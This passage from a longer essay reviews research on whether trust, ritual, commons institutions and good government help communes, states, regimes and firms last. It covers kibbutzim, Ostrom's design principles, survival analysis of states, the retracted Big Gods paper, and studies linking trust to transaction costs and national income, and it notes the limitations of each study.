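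The religious kibbutzim also produced more per person than the secular ones in every decade of their history, and came through Israel's economic crisis of the 1980s with little damage. Ruffle and Sosis suggest that ritual helped by encouraging self-restraint, though they acknowledge that investment decisions and political connections may also have mattered.

An earlier experiment with the same game limits what these findings can show about morality, because kibbutz members' restraint applied only to fellow members. They cooperated more with one another than city residents did, but when they played against people from the city, they took 35.2 shekels on average, almost exactly what city residents took from one another.

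### Water, pasture and fish

People who share an irrigation canal or a pasture face the problem in the envelope game every season, because each gains by taking more, but all lose if everyone does. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed such resources themselves, in some cases for centuries. The long-lived examples in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) include mountain pastures in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let people send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, which neighbours could easily check.

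Ostrom looked for what the durable institutions had in common and proposed eight "design principles":

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more.
- Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.
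- Users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- In large systems, small local groups handle local matters within larger organisations.

Ostrom examined failures as well as long-lived cases, which reduces the risk of survivorship bias in her list of principles. The failures included Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where most of the principles were missing. She classed the fishery at Alanya, whose members had designed their own system of fishing rights, as fragile.

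Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás ran a much broader test in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They gathered 91 studies, covering both failures and successes, and found the principles well supported. They also split three of the principles into parts. For instance, they separated clear limits on who belongs to the group from clear limits on the resource, because a village may know exactly who its fishers are even when the fish don't stay within a fixed area.

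This is better evidence than a collection of famous survivors, but the cases still aren't a random sample, and some of the principles are hard to judge independently of the outcome. A researcher who knows that a fishery collapsed may easily decide that its rules didn't suit local conditions. Causation can also run the other way, since people whose fishery is failing may stop paying for monitors.

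Religion can support such institutions too. Ruffle and Sosis describe the rice farmers of Bali, who share water from a volcanic lake through a network of channels with a temple at every branch. Prosocial World (2013) described a project to code 48 case studies of shared resources for religion's role in each of Ostrom's principles. One possibility under study was that some groups rely on religion for a task that others manage equally well without religion.

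Ostrom's principles are also easier to defend morally than a ban on coffee or on letters from outside. Most people would want a say in the rules they live under, and would want a first mistake to be punished lightly, even if neither made their institution last longer. But the first principle leaves open who should be allowed in. In 1483, the people of Törbel barred outsiders who acquired land in the village from using the common pasture. The rule may have protected the grass, but it also meant a newcomer could live beside the pasture for years without the right to graze a cow there.

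### Is a long life a success?

Kanter, whose 1972 study of nineteenth-century communes shaped much of this research, counted a commune as successful if it lasted twenty-five years. Later scholars called the figure arbitrary and argued that a commune should be judged by its own aims. Someone who joins an ecovillage to live with less waste may care little whether it lasts for decades. Members of Dancing Rabbit, an ecovillage in Missouri, cut their use of electricity and water to about a tenth of the American average. Even if the village closed, it would have shown that people can live that way.

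Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, tried to replace longevity with satisfaction as the measure of success. They sent a survey to more than 1,400 communities and used 215 of the replies. Thirteen questions asked whether the community's way of making decisions was fair, worked well, included everyone and so on. Neither a community's age nor the number of commitments it required of new members predicted its score. Communities without leaders, where members had an equal part in decisions, scored 0.88 points higher than the rest on a ten-point scale.

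This supports the view that a community can last a long time without satisfying its members. But the scale measures only their satisfaction with how the community makes decisions, which is one part of life there, and equal power is likely to raise that score almost by definition. Usually one person answered for the whole community, and that person may have wanted it to look good. The survey also covered only communities that still existed, so it missed people whose dissatisfaction had broken up their communities.

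Longevity is some evidence about members' welfare when they can leave freely. People who stay for forty years despite having good alternatives presumably find something there worth having. But several of the requirements that Sosis and Bressler counted make leaving harder. A woman who handed over her savings when she joined, and who has had little contact with outsiders for ten years, may stay because she has no money and nowhere to go. As with foot-binding, the practice then lasts partly because anyone who gives it up alone loses so much.

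Suppose one commune forbids its members to write to their families and lasts sixty years, while another permits it and lasts eight. The ban may have caused the difference, and may even have kept out free riders and made everyone's work lighter. Someone deciding whether to impose the ban would still have to judge whether those benefits justify cutting people off from their families, and couldn't infer the answer from how long each commune lasted.

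The sacrifices members make to prove their commitment can also use up the benefits they protect, so a group can grow more secure while its members gain little. Ruffle and Sosis cite work by the economist Eli Berman on Israel's Ultra-Orthodox communities, where members prove their commitment partly through long religious study. Berman argued that government subsidies made membership more valuable, which led members to sacrifice even more to show that they deserved it. On average, men stayed in religious schools and out of paid work until age 40.

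The person who suffers in a ritual may not be the one who chose to send the signal. Sosis and Alcorta include painful initiations and genital cutting among costly rituals, and interpret genital cutting as a signal of a woman's fidelity. But when parents have a young girl cut, she bears the pain without having chosen to signal anything.

Adults who join a commune can weigh its rules beforehand, and their consent is some defence of even a harsh rule. Children born there have not made that choice. Nearly all the adults in a commune that lasts six years will have chosen to join, but in one that lasts sixty, many may have grown up there, with no savings of their own and no friends outside.

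## Which states and regimes last

Almost everyone who has lived under a state was born into it or conquered by it, so a state's long survival is weaker evidence of its members' consent than a commune's long survival. But the records of states span thousands of years, long enough to study whether states become more or less likely to collapse as they age.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) uses survival analysis to study 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. Doctors use the same method to study deaths, and engineers use it to study breakdowns. Its central measure is the hazard rate, which is the share of states reaching a given age that end within a fixed period after it, such as a year. The table follows 1,000 invented states and gives the hazard rate for each fifty-year period.

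| Age in years | States at the start | States that end | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 50–100 | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| 100–150 | 720 | 180 | 25% |
| 150–200 | 540 | 180 | 33% |
| 200–250 | 360 | 120 | 33% |
| 250–300 | 240 | 80 | 33% |

A state that reaches the age of 250 is more likely to end in the next 50 years than it was at 50. Fewer states end between the ages of 250 and 300 than between 50 and 100, but only because so few are left by then.

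The real states followed a curve of this shape, with their risk of ending rising steeply for about two centuries and then levelling off. The human risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to a University of Exeter summary of the research. That is why hardly anyone lives much beyond 100, while a few states have lasted many times longer than most.

An earlier study, Arbesman (2011), found no ageing. The lifetimes of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600 fitted an exponential distribution, the pattern that a constant risk of collapse produces. On that result, an empire that has lasted 200 years is as likely to fall in the next year as one that has lasted 20. With so small a sample, a gradual rise in risk would have been hard to detect.

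Scheffer's results suggest that, for the first two centuries at least, an older state is at greater risk of ending than a younger one. *Theories and Models*, a survey of attempts to predict collapse, describes Nassim Taleb's contrasting idea that the longer something that doesn't physically wear out has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. If that were true of states, age would be a sign of robustness, which would help Campbell's case for respecting old traditions. Customs may age differently from states, since many outlive the states that enforced them.

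The rising hazard is more striking because states differ in how fragile they are. Suppose half of all states are fragile, with a 50% chance of ending in any fifty years, and half are sturdy, with a 10% chance. The overall hazard is 30% in the first fifty years and 24% in the next, because many of the fragile states have gone, although no state has become safer. This sorting lowers the measured hazard with age, yet Scheffer and colleagues found that it rises. Sorting may also explain why the hazard levels off, if states keep weakening while the frailest drop out.

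The low risk in the early years is less certain. A kingdom that fell apart after three years may have left no trace, or historians may never have thought of it as a state. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African countries, found that in some of them the risk of political change was high when a political system was new, then fell, and later rose again. It counted changes of political system rather than the ends of states, but it suggests that complete records might show a high risk in the early years of states too.

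### What counts as an end

Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, built the main dataset. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that take resources by force from the population of a territory and impose rules on it. To qualify, a state had to rule continuously beyond a single city and have an authority that didn't depend on its ruler's charisma. These criteria would exclude many short-lived conquests.

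The dates follow common expert opinion about when each state began and ended. An end may be the collapse of a whole political and economic order, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or a change of constitution, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. A rebellion that removed a tyrant and an invasion that enslaved a population can both appear in the data only as a final year.

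Experts also disagree about which dates to use. In *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (Bangladesh Post, 2025), a reprinted BBC article, Kemp gives the example of the Byzantine Empire, which may have ended in 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople and divided up the territory, or in 1453, when the Ottomans took the city. The choice changes the empire's lifespan by 249 years, which is longer than the average state lasted.

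The researchers tried to address these problems in several ways. They used both early and late estimates for each date, and the ageing pattern remained when they left out dynasties. They also found it in 291 political units from Seshat, a large database of world history. Kemp had already used Seshat as a source, so this result is weaker confirmation than an independent database would give. The Cambridge research centre CSER describes another version of the dataset, in which a state ends only if it loses independence for more than 25 years.

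This evidence doesn't show why older states are more fragile. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense as possible causes, but they didn't test these explanations. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical research on history, reports one test of an environmental explanation, in which Kondor and Turchin concluded that exhausted soil could not account for the booms and busts of early farming populations.

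Scheffer told the Dutch university magazine Resource that states with different constitutional forms had very similar chances of survival (*Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, 2023). But a state's constitutional form isn't the same as the quality of its government, since a monarchy, for example, can be fair or predatory.

### Whether good government lasts

Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Collapse and State Failure*, measured that quality directly for 30 premodern states around the world. They asked whether people could make their complaints heard, whether taxes and courts were fair, and whether the state provided public goods such as roads and food reserves. They also asked whether the state caught corrupt officials, and whether rulers accepted limits on their power and could lose office for breaking them. From the answers they scored each state on public goods,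 administration and control over rulers, then combined the three into a single score for good government.

High scores were much more common where the state depended mainly on the taxes, labour and military service of ordinary people. Blanton and colleagues explain that taxpayers who feel cheated can evade their taxes, move away or rebel, so rulers who need their money have more reason to govern well than rulers who control great wealth of their own.

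The better-governed states had more trade, and Blanton and colleagues judged that their people were better fed and had a higher standard of living, though this was hard to quantify. But the main features of their policies lasted only slightly longer, an average of 166.1 years against 152.4 years in the 14 more authoritarian states. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though with so few states the study could have missed a real advantage of several decades. Someone who compared only how long these governments lasted would have seen almost no difference between them, although life under them was very different.

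When the better-governed states fell, they tended to suffer worse declines. Blanton and colleagues called a decline "major" if population, farming and the economy shrank badly across the whole territory, and "minor" if the regime ended with little such damage. Among the 19 states that fit either description, those with major declines had significantly higher scores for good government (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time).

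Blanton and colleagues suggest that good government had connected people through roads, markets and specialised work, so more collapsed when it failed. A simpler explanation is that prosperous states had more to lose. If one region's harvest drops from 100 to 60 and another's from 60 to 50, the first suffers the worse collapse, but its people still eat better.

They also propose a moral cause. When a state depends on a bargain with its taxpayers and its rulers break their side, taxpayers become unwilling to pay, and public services and the control of corruption then fail too. Their four examples are Ming China, Mughal India, the Roman Empire after Augustus and the Republic of Venice. The Mughal emperor Akbar had promised religious neutrality and recruited Hindus into his government. The next two emperors kept to his policy, but from about the 1650s their successor, Aurangzeb, favoured Islam,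 taxed Hindus more heavily than Muslims and approved the destruction of new temples. Revolts followed, farming declined, and a century later the empire couldn't hold back the English East India Company.

The timing is less convincing in two of the other cases. Ming emperors were already neglecting their duties early in the fifteenth century, but the dynasty lasted until 1644. In Venice in the 1620s, the responsible council failed to punish the family of the Doge, the head of state, for breaking the law, but the republic survived until Napoleon arrived in 1797. By then trade had shifted to the Atlantic, which would have hurt Venice even under an honest Doge. Blanton and colleagues also picked these four cases because they could trace the collapse to the leaders. To find out how dangerous such leaders are, we would also have to count the states that had selfish rulers and survived unharmed.

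### Regimes born in violent revolution

The strongest evidence against the idea that decency helps governments last comes from twentieth-century dictatorships. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) compares authoritarian regimes founded in violent social revolution with all others between 1900 and 2015. A social revolution here means an overthrow of the old order from below, after which the new rulers try to transform both state and society, as in Russia, China and Cuba. The revolutionary regimes held power for nearly 40 years on average and the others for 15, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*, which summarises the study.

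Levitsky and Way (2022) expanded the research into a book. They point out that every communist regime that survived into the twenty-first century began in violent revolution. Angola and Mozambique, the only Soviet client states in sub-Saharan Africa that outlasted the Cold War, also had revolutionary origins.

In their explanation, revolutionaries who seize land or attack the church provoke a counter-revolution, and often a foreign war. If the regime survives, the fighting leaves it with a united ruling elite, a large and loyal army and police force, and no rival organisations. Leaders who remember the war are unlikely to defect, officers who fought for the party are unlikely to stage a coup, and protesters have no independent body to organise them.

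Levitsky and Way also count the revolutionaries who failed. The Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919 lasted only a few months, and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the Taliban of the 1990s provoked wars that removed them from power. Including such cases keeps survivorship bias out of the average. But a movement that wins a civil war may have been unusually disciplined from the start, and that discipline would then explain both its victory and its long rule.

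A 2023 review of Levitsky and Way's book, *Revolution and Dictatorship*, raises a different objection, that communist rule may account for some of the durability they attribute to revolution. Only six of the 20 revolutionary regimes developed all three strengths, and all six were communist or nearly so. Levitsky and Way also left out 13 regimes that they considered to be under foreign control. Six of these were communist governments in eastern Europe that lasted for decades without coming to power through a revolution of this kind. Communist rule is unlikely to explain all of the durability, because its correlation with revolutionary origin was only 0.218 in the data. Algeria's non-communist regime has lasted six decades with just one of the three strengths and a good deal of oil.

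The comparison shows that a dictatorship can stay in power for an unusually long time after starting a war with part of its own population. It covers only dictatorships, so it can't show that they outlast democracies.

### Consent, force and rivals

Consent, force or a lack of rivals could each keep a government in power, and we can't tell which from its lifespan alone. If a party has banned the unions, taken over the newspapers and jailed every other politician, it may rule for sixty years without anyone learning how many people support it. Some revolutionary regimes had popular support, especially early on. But two of the strengths that Levitsky and Way describe, loyal security forces and the destruction of rivals, would protect an unpopular government at least as well as a popular one.

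For premodern states, the rivals that mattered most were often foreign. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa. About 30% of the simulated states fell to internal crises, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The crises came when the population had grown and too many members of the elite were competing for too few positions. A small, fair state next to an expanding empire would have had poor prospects in such a world. Size protected states from invasion, but large states didn't last correspondingly longer, because the largest empires all fell to internal crises. Those crises were built into the simulation, so it can't confirm that they brought down real empires.

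Kemp, however, argues in *Goliath's Curse* that large exploitative states look strong while autocracy and complexity hide their weaknesses, according to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*. Consistent with this, Blanton and colleagues found that the more authoritarian states they studied had more tax rebellions, factional violence and disputed successions. But those states kept their policies in place for about as long as the others. Discontent may have made them unpleasant to live in and dangerous to rule without much reducing how long they lasted.

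### Missing gods

Many scholars have argued that religion helped large societies form. According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, people who believe that a god punishes cheating can trust strangers who share the belief, which lets them cooperate in far larger groups. If so, belief in moralising gods should have come before societies grew large and complex.

In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat data on 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years to test whether belief in moralising gods helped societies grow large. They reported that moralising gods tended to appear only after a society had passed about a million people, so belief in them could hardly have made that growth possible.

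Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that about 60% of the entries on moralising gods were blank, mostly for smaller societies, because no evidence survived either way. The original analysis had treated the blanks as evidence that people held no such belief. When Beheim's team left the blanks out, or estimated them by standard methods, moralising gods came first instead.

An invented kingdom shows how this could happen. Its population passes a million in 500 BC, and its people begin to write in 300 BC. One of their first texts mentions a god who punishes liars. If a researcher enters "unknown" for everything before 300 BC, the belief could have appeared before or after the population reached a million. If the researcher enters "absent", the belief appears in the data two hundred years after the population reached a million. But that date only records when writing began, and writing tends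 to come with large states.

Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. They and others in the Seshat project then collected new and broader measures of belief in supernatural punishment. Their new analysis again concluded that such beliefs hadn't driven the growth of complex societies, but this time it found that warfare, supported by productive farming, had encouraged both the beliefs and the growth. Several of Beheim's co-authors had helped to develop the Big Gods hypothesis, and members of the original team led the new analysis, so both sides had a stake in the result.

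A reader could have drawn three different morals from this history within about four years. In 2019 the data seemed to show that large societies arose without fear of divine punishment. After Beheim's correction, they seemed to show that this fear came first and might have made civilisation possible. The reanalysis made both large societies and moralising religion look like products of war. The first reversal came entirely from how researchers filled in missing data.

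Scores for good government could be distorted in the same way. A state that taxed people fairly could score too low if its tax registers burned, and one that carved its laws in stone could look better governed than it was.

### When a state ends

Ordinary people may not lose much when their state ends. Kemp argues that many premodern states were predatory, and that many communities survived even a full collapse and some prospered. He cites a calculation that inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three quarters of the theoretical maximum, at which one person would own everything beyond what the rest need to stay alive. Farmers who had paid taxes that supported this inequality might welcome the end of those taxes.

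That calculation measures how unequal the empire was, not what happened to farmers afterwards. The end of a state could also be a disaster. In Mycenaean Greece, people lost their government, writing and monumental buildings, and the population fell. *The people's history of collapse*, an essay that discusses Kemp's work, stresses that the effects depend heavily on where and when people lived. Blanton and colleagues' results suggest that the effects also depended on how people had been governed, since the worst declines tended to follow better governments.

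Evidence about survivors can make a collapse look less harmful than it was. Suppose a hundred families each farm one field and give half the harvest to a landlord whom the state protects. The state falls, the landlord flees, and forty families die in the fighting and the hunger that follows. The other sixty now keep everything they grow. An archaeologist who compared their skeletons with their parents' would correctly find that the survivors were better fed. Even if the archaeologist counted the dead families as keeping nothing, the average amount kept by the original hundred families would rise from 0.5 of a field's crop to 0.6.

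## Trust and the cost of coordination

The argument that honesty helps groups last is usually that groups spend less on guards, inspections and lawsuits when their members trust each other. These savings are easier to study than survival. Researchers can measure hours of haggling or count purchasing staff within a few years, but firms and states may take decades to fail, and they fail for many reasons.

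### When checking pays

Suppose a shop buys fruit by the crate. Checking a crate costs 3 and lets the shop send it back if the fruit is bad. Accepting a bad crate costs the shop 20. If 10% of crates are bad, a shop that never checks loses an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 per crate, which is less than the 3 it would spend on checking. Checking saves money only when more than 3/20, or 15%, of crates are bad. The table gives the shop's average cost per crate in two other cases.

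| | 30% of crates are bad | 1% of crates are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Shop checks every crate | 3 | 3 |
| Shop checks nothing | 6 | 0.2 |

Only a shop in the first column will check its crates, so honest suppliers save the shop 2.8 a crate. Dishonest suppliers also make trade more expensive for honest ones. When 30% of crates are bad, the shop pays 3 to open each crate, including the good ones, so it will probably offer less for the fruit.

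Trust saves a shop money only if its suppliers are honest. With the less honest suppliers in the first column, trusting costs 6 a crate and checking costs 3. Checking also costs 3 with the suppliers in the second column, where trusting would cost only 0.2. But once a shop stops checking, a supplier can slip in bad fruit with little risk of being caught right away, so the saving lasts only if something else keeps suppliers honest, such as conscience or fear for their reputation.

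Checking is a transaction cost, one of the costs of making a deal and holding people to it. Dyer and Chu (1997), in *The Economic Value of Trust in Supplier-Buyer Relations*, list the others as finding a partner, negotiating a contract and enforcing it. Partners who expect each other to be fair needn't write a clause for every possibility. If the price of steel jumps and a supplier loses money on this year's parts, it can rely on the buyer to make up the loss next year. Such partners also argue less about who is to blame when something goes wrong. Trust can help people share information too. A supplier that admits to a fault in its factory may get help fixing it, but it will risk the admission only if it trusts the buyer not to exploit it.

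### Carmakers and their suppliers

Dyer and Chu tested these ideas on eight carmakers: General Motors, Ford and Chrysler in the United States, Toyota and Nissan in Japan, and Hyundai, Daewoo and Kia in Korea. The car parts trade is a good place to test trust because suppliers often buy machinery that is useful only for one customer's models, which leaves them vulnerable if that customer treats them badly. The 1997 draft covered 453 supplier-carmaker relationships.

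At each supplier, the person who dealt with the carmaker answered three questions on a seven-point scale about whether the supplier trusted the carmaker to treat it fairly, whether the carmaker had a reputation for keeping its promises, and whether the carmaker would take unfair advantage given the chance. The same person estimated how much of their face-to-face time the two companies spent negotiating prices and contracts or assigning blame for problems.

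The two most trusted carmakers spent about 21% of their meeting time with suppliers on these activities, and the least trusted spent 47%. Dyer and Chu also divided the value of the parts each carmaker bought by the number of people it employed to buy them, including lawyers and support staff. The published version, *The Role of Trustworthiness in Reducing Transaction Costs and Improving Performance* (2003), used 344 relationships and reported purchasing costs five times higher for the least trusted carmaker.

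An executive at one supplier said a carmaker had lost the company's trust by sending the supplier's blueprints to rival suppliers to see whether they could make the part more cheaply. The supplier was now taking its new designs to a different carmaker.

These contrasts are between individual companies, and with only eight carmakers, many other differences could have contributed. One Korean carmaker had fairly efficient purchasing without much trust from its suppliers, perhaps because its staff worked longer hours. The link was much weaker across individual relationships, where the correlation between trust and time spent on bargaining and blame was −0.18, so differences in trust accounted for only about 3% of the differences in time. The link was stronger in the United States, and in Japan it was too weak to distinguish from zero. Japanese suppliers trusted their customers far more than American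 suppliers did, but spent almost as much of their meeting time on bargaining and blame (29%, compared with 31% in the United States).

The direction of cause is also uncertain. A supplier may distrust a carmaker because the carmaker haggles over everything. A manager who is angry with a customer may also remember more haggling than there was. The survey covered only relationships that still existed, so if the worst cheating had already driven some suppliers away, the study would have missed the cases where distrust cost most.

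*The Determinants of Inter-Firm trust in Supplier-Automaker Relationships* (1997) found that Japanese carmakers were better than American ones at winning the trust of American suppliers that sold to both. This suggests that the suppliers were responding to how a customer behaved. If trust depended mainly on national culture, Japanese carmakers should have lost much of this advantage in America.

### Honesty or competence?

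A buyer may trust a brake supplier because it is honest or because it makes good brakes, and only the first reason has much to do with morality. Connelly, Crook and colleagues (2018) compared the two kinds of trust in *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, combining 150 samples that covered 37,366 relationships between organisations.

| Correlation with | Trust in a partner's integrity | Trust in a partner's competence |
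|---|---|---|
| Costs of monitoring, renegotiating and haggling | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Costs of negotiating and writing contracts | −0.06 | 0.07 |

Trust in a partner's integrity was associated with much lower costs once the organisations were working together. It made little difference to the cost of contracts, although saving on lawyers is one of the most common arguments for trust. Trust in a partner's competence was associated with slightly more elaborate contracts. Connelly and colleagues suggest that organisations attempt more ambitious projects with a capable partner, so they have more to put in writing.

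The figure of −0.50 probably overstates how much honesty saves. On one of the questionnaires behind it, managers answered whether they sometimes needed to be cautious with a supplier, and "no" counted as trust. A manager who sees no need for caution will monitor less, so part of the correlation comes from asking nearly the same question twice. The two kinds of trust are also hard to separate. Connelly and colleagues classed confidence that a supplier would keep its promises as trust in its competence, though most people consider keeping promises a moral matter.

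None of this research followed firms to see whether the trusted ones survived longer. Connelly and colleagues note that excessive transaction costs make a partnership more likely to dissolve, but both firms can survive the end of a partnership. The later history of the American carmakers doesn't suggest a simple link between trust and survival. General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009, and Ford did not. Dyer and Chu kept the companies' scores anonymous, but only one company can have been the least trusted, so at least one of the two bankrupt companies ranked above it. A company that runs its purchasing cheaply can still fail because it has too much debt or makes cars that people don't want.

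### Trust and national income

If distrust makes one carmaker's purchasing expensive, widespread distrust might hold back a whole economy. *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (Knack and Keefer, 1997) looked for this effect in 29 market economies. It used the World Values Survey, which asks people whether most people can be trusted, and found that countries with more trust and stronger civic norms performed better economically.

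They also found more trust in countries with higher and more equal incomes, better education, and institutions that stop leaders from preying on the public. Any of these could account for the result. A well-paid worker can afford to lose a day's wages to a swindler, and so can take more chances on strangers. Courts that restrain the powerful may make people both richer and more trusting. With only 29 countries, it is hard to separate so many influences.

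One way round this is to look at change over time. A country with good harbours may be richer and more trusting than a landlocked one, but harbours that were always there can't easily explain why its trust and income both rose over sixty years. Surveys of trust in many countries go back only to the 1980s, so *Inherited Trust and Growth* (Algan and Cahuc, 2010) uses the trust of immigrants' descendants in America as a substitute for earlier surveys.

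Children tend to resemble their parents in how much they trust people. If Italian immigrants brought Italian levels of trust to America, their descendants' trust may partly reflect how much Italians trusted people when the family left. Algan and Cahuc sorted respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, by country of ancestry, generation and date of birth. They treated the answers of an American born in 1950 whose parents and grandparents were all born in the United States as evidence about trust in the ancestral country before 1910.

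In this way, they estimated inherited trust in 24 countries or regions for 1935 and 2000, each time using attitudes that families had brought over at least 25 years earlier. This gap makes reverse causation less likely, because a country's income in 2000 can't have influenced people who left before 1975. They also adjusted for age, education, income and religion.

On these estimates, trust changed a good deal over the century. In the earlier period, Americans of French descent were 4 percentage points more likely than those of Swedish descent to trust others. By the later period, inherited trust had risen among Swedish Americans and fallen among French Americans. Countries where inherited trust rose relative to Sweden also tended to have faster income growth than Sweden, and the changes in trust accounted for 45% of the differences in income growth.

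Algan and Cahuc then calculated how much higher each country's income in 2000 would have been if its people had inherited as much trust as Swedes:

| Country or region | Estimated gain in income |
|---|---|
| Africa | 546% |
| Russia | 69% |
| Mexico | 59% |
| Italy | 17% |
| France | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 6% |

The figure for Africa is hard to believe. It was calculated as if the continent were one country, and most Americans who gave Africa as their origin in these surveys descended from people whom slave traders brought over before 1808. Their distrust may have far more to do with slavery and segregation in America than with anything in twentieth-century Africa. But the main correlation held when Africa was excluded. Inherited trust was also seldom the largest influence on poorer countries. By the same method, for example, Russia would have gained 168% from sharing Sweden's fixed characteristics,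 such as its geography and legal tradition.

More generally, Americans' answers may not measure trust in the countries their ancestors came from. For 2000, inherited trust accounted for only 19% of the variation in the trust that people in those countries reported. Inherited trust in 1935 had no relationship with trust in those countries in 2000. Algan and Cahuc take this to mean that the countries had changed, and point out that the differences between ancestry groups in 1935 were too large to be due to chance. But a poor measure of trust in 1935 would also have no relationship with trust in 2000.

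In a comment on the study, also titled *Inherited Trust and Growth*, Müller, Uslaner and Torgler (2012) strengthened this doubt. They showed that most of the trust estimates for 1935 relied on tiny samples, and that the World Values Survey for 2000 contained many odd results. They didn't dispute the link between inherited trust and growth, but that link is hard to interpret when trust may have been badly measured.

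### Distrust that outlives its cause

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) asked where distrust comes from. At first, most of the Africans shipped across the Atlantic and Indian Oceans had been captured by states in wars and raids. As the trade went on, ordinary people began to enslave one another through kidnapping and trickery, and some sold friends and relatives. Nunn and Wantchekon suspected that people in the worst affected groups learned to trust nobody, and that their descendants still trust less.

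To test this, they estimated how many slaves traders had taken from each ethnic group between 1400 and 1900. They compared these figures with answers to the 2005 Afrobarometer, a survey of public opinion in African countries. People whose ethnic groups had lost more members to the slave trade trusted others less.

The slave trade might have taken more people from groups that were already distrustful. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon used the distance from each group's historical homeland to the coast, which affected how many people the traders took but couldn't have been changed by distrust. They adjusted for how far from the coast each person lived in 2005. They also studied people who had moved away from their ancestors' territory, and concluded that most of the effect came from beliefs and norms people carried with them.

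The method assumes that ancestral distance from the coast affected trust only through the slave trade. But European merchants, missionaries and colonial officials tended to reach coastal peoples first, and their arrival could have affected trust too. Nunn and Wantchekon tested this assumption in several ways, and every test supported it. Conley and Kelly's criticism of persistence studies is also relevant here, because neighbouring ethnic groups share much of their history.

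Later surveys have given mixed results. *Narrow and scientific replication*, a reanalysis by other researchers, reproduced the original findings and confirmed them with Afrobarometer data from 2008, which added two countries and more ethnic groups. Zanella (2025) also reproduced the 2005 results exactly. But some of the central findings did not appear in surveys conducted after the original paper was published. If families had passed distrust down for more than a century, it shouldn't have disappeared within a decade. Either trust changes faster than the theory implies, or chance or differences between the surveys affected some of the results.

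In *Modern Slavery and Mistrust*, Cao and Rusch (2025) examined recent human trafficking in Romania and India. People trusted each other less in regions with more recorded victims. This fits the idea that enslavement destroys trust, though traffickers may also find it easier to work where neighbours don't look out for one another.

Distrust was a sensible response to the slave trade. Someone who refused to follow an acquaintance to a distant market might have stayed free as a result. This matches the column of the fruit example where 30% of crates are bad and paying 3 avoids a loss of 6. If the danger then falls to 1%, that person's grandchildren will pay 3 to avoid losing 0.2 for as long as they keep the habit. So a culture of distrust that lasted for centuries and once saved lives could still be making everyone poorer now.

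### Trust among wrongdoers

People who break the law need trust even more than law-abiding people, who can go to court when someone cheats them. A smuggler can't sue a partner who disappears with the cargo, and the bakers in the earlier example can't sue each other for breaking their agreement to keep the price of bread high. A gang that buys rifles by the crate faces the same choice as the shop that buys fruit, and honest suppliers save it the same 2.8 a crate.

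Competition authorities in the United States and the European Union use distrust against price-fixing cartels by offering immunity to the first member to confess. The offer gives each member a reason to suspect the others. If the cartel collapses as a result, the public gains from the firms' distrust because the cartel's customers pay less.

Close social ties can also help a political movement recruit, whatever it stands for. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtlaender and Voth, 2017) examined 229 German towns and cities between the wars. It found that people joined the Nazi Party faster in places with more clubs per head, including choirs, bowling clubs and animal breeders' associations. Club density made no such difference in German states with more stable governments.

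Knack and Keefer found that membership of formal groups was unrelated to both trust and economic performance, so clubs may have helped the Nazis mainly by giving recruiters a chance to meet people rather than by building trust. But anyone who treats active clubs as a sign of a healthy society still has to explain why they helped a party that set out to destroy German democracy.

Even lawful partners can save money at other people's expense. Suppose each bad crate costs a shop 20 and makes customers ill, costing them another 80. If 10% of crates are bad, the shop saves 1 per crate by trusting its suppliers, because it loses an average of 2 instead of paying 3 to check, while its customers lose an average of 8. Counting everyone's losses, checking is worthwhile when more than 3% of crates are bad, but it saves the shop money only when more than 15% are. A study of the shop's accounts would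 correctly report that trust had cut its costs, but would leave out the customers' losses.

Similarly, Dyer and Chu measured costs to carmakers and their suppliers, but not to factory workers, drivers or people who breathe exhaust fumes. Further research could include these groups and measure how much trust saves, who receives the savings and who is made worse off. Suppose it found that a hospital buying vaccines and a militia buying rifles save the same amount per crate by dealing with people they trust. Researchers could also count the patients who recovered and the villagers who were shot, but they would need a moral judgement to call the first saving good and the second bad.

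## Honesty and the speed of repair

A hospital that gives a patient the wrong drug has to fix whatever caused the mistake, such as two drugs with nearly identical labels on the same shelf. It also has to repair its relationship with the patient, who needs an explanation and perhaps money. The hospital can do one without the other, for example by separating the drugs but telling the patient nothing, or by apologising and paying but leaving the drugs where they were.

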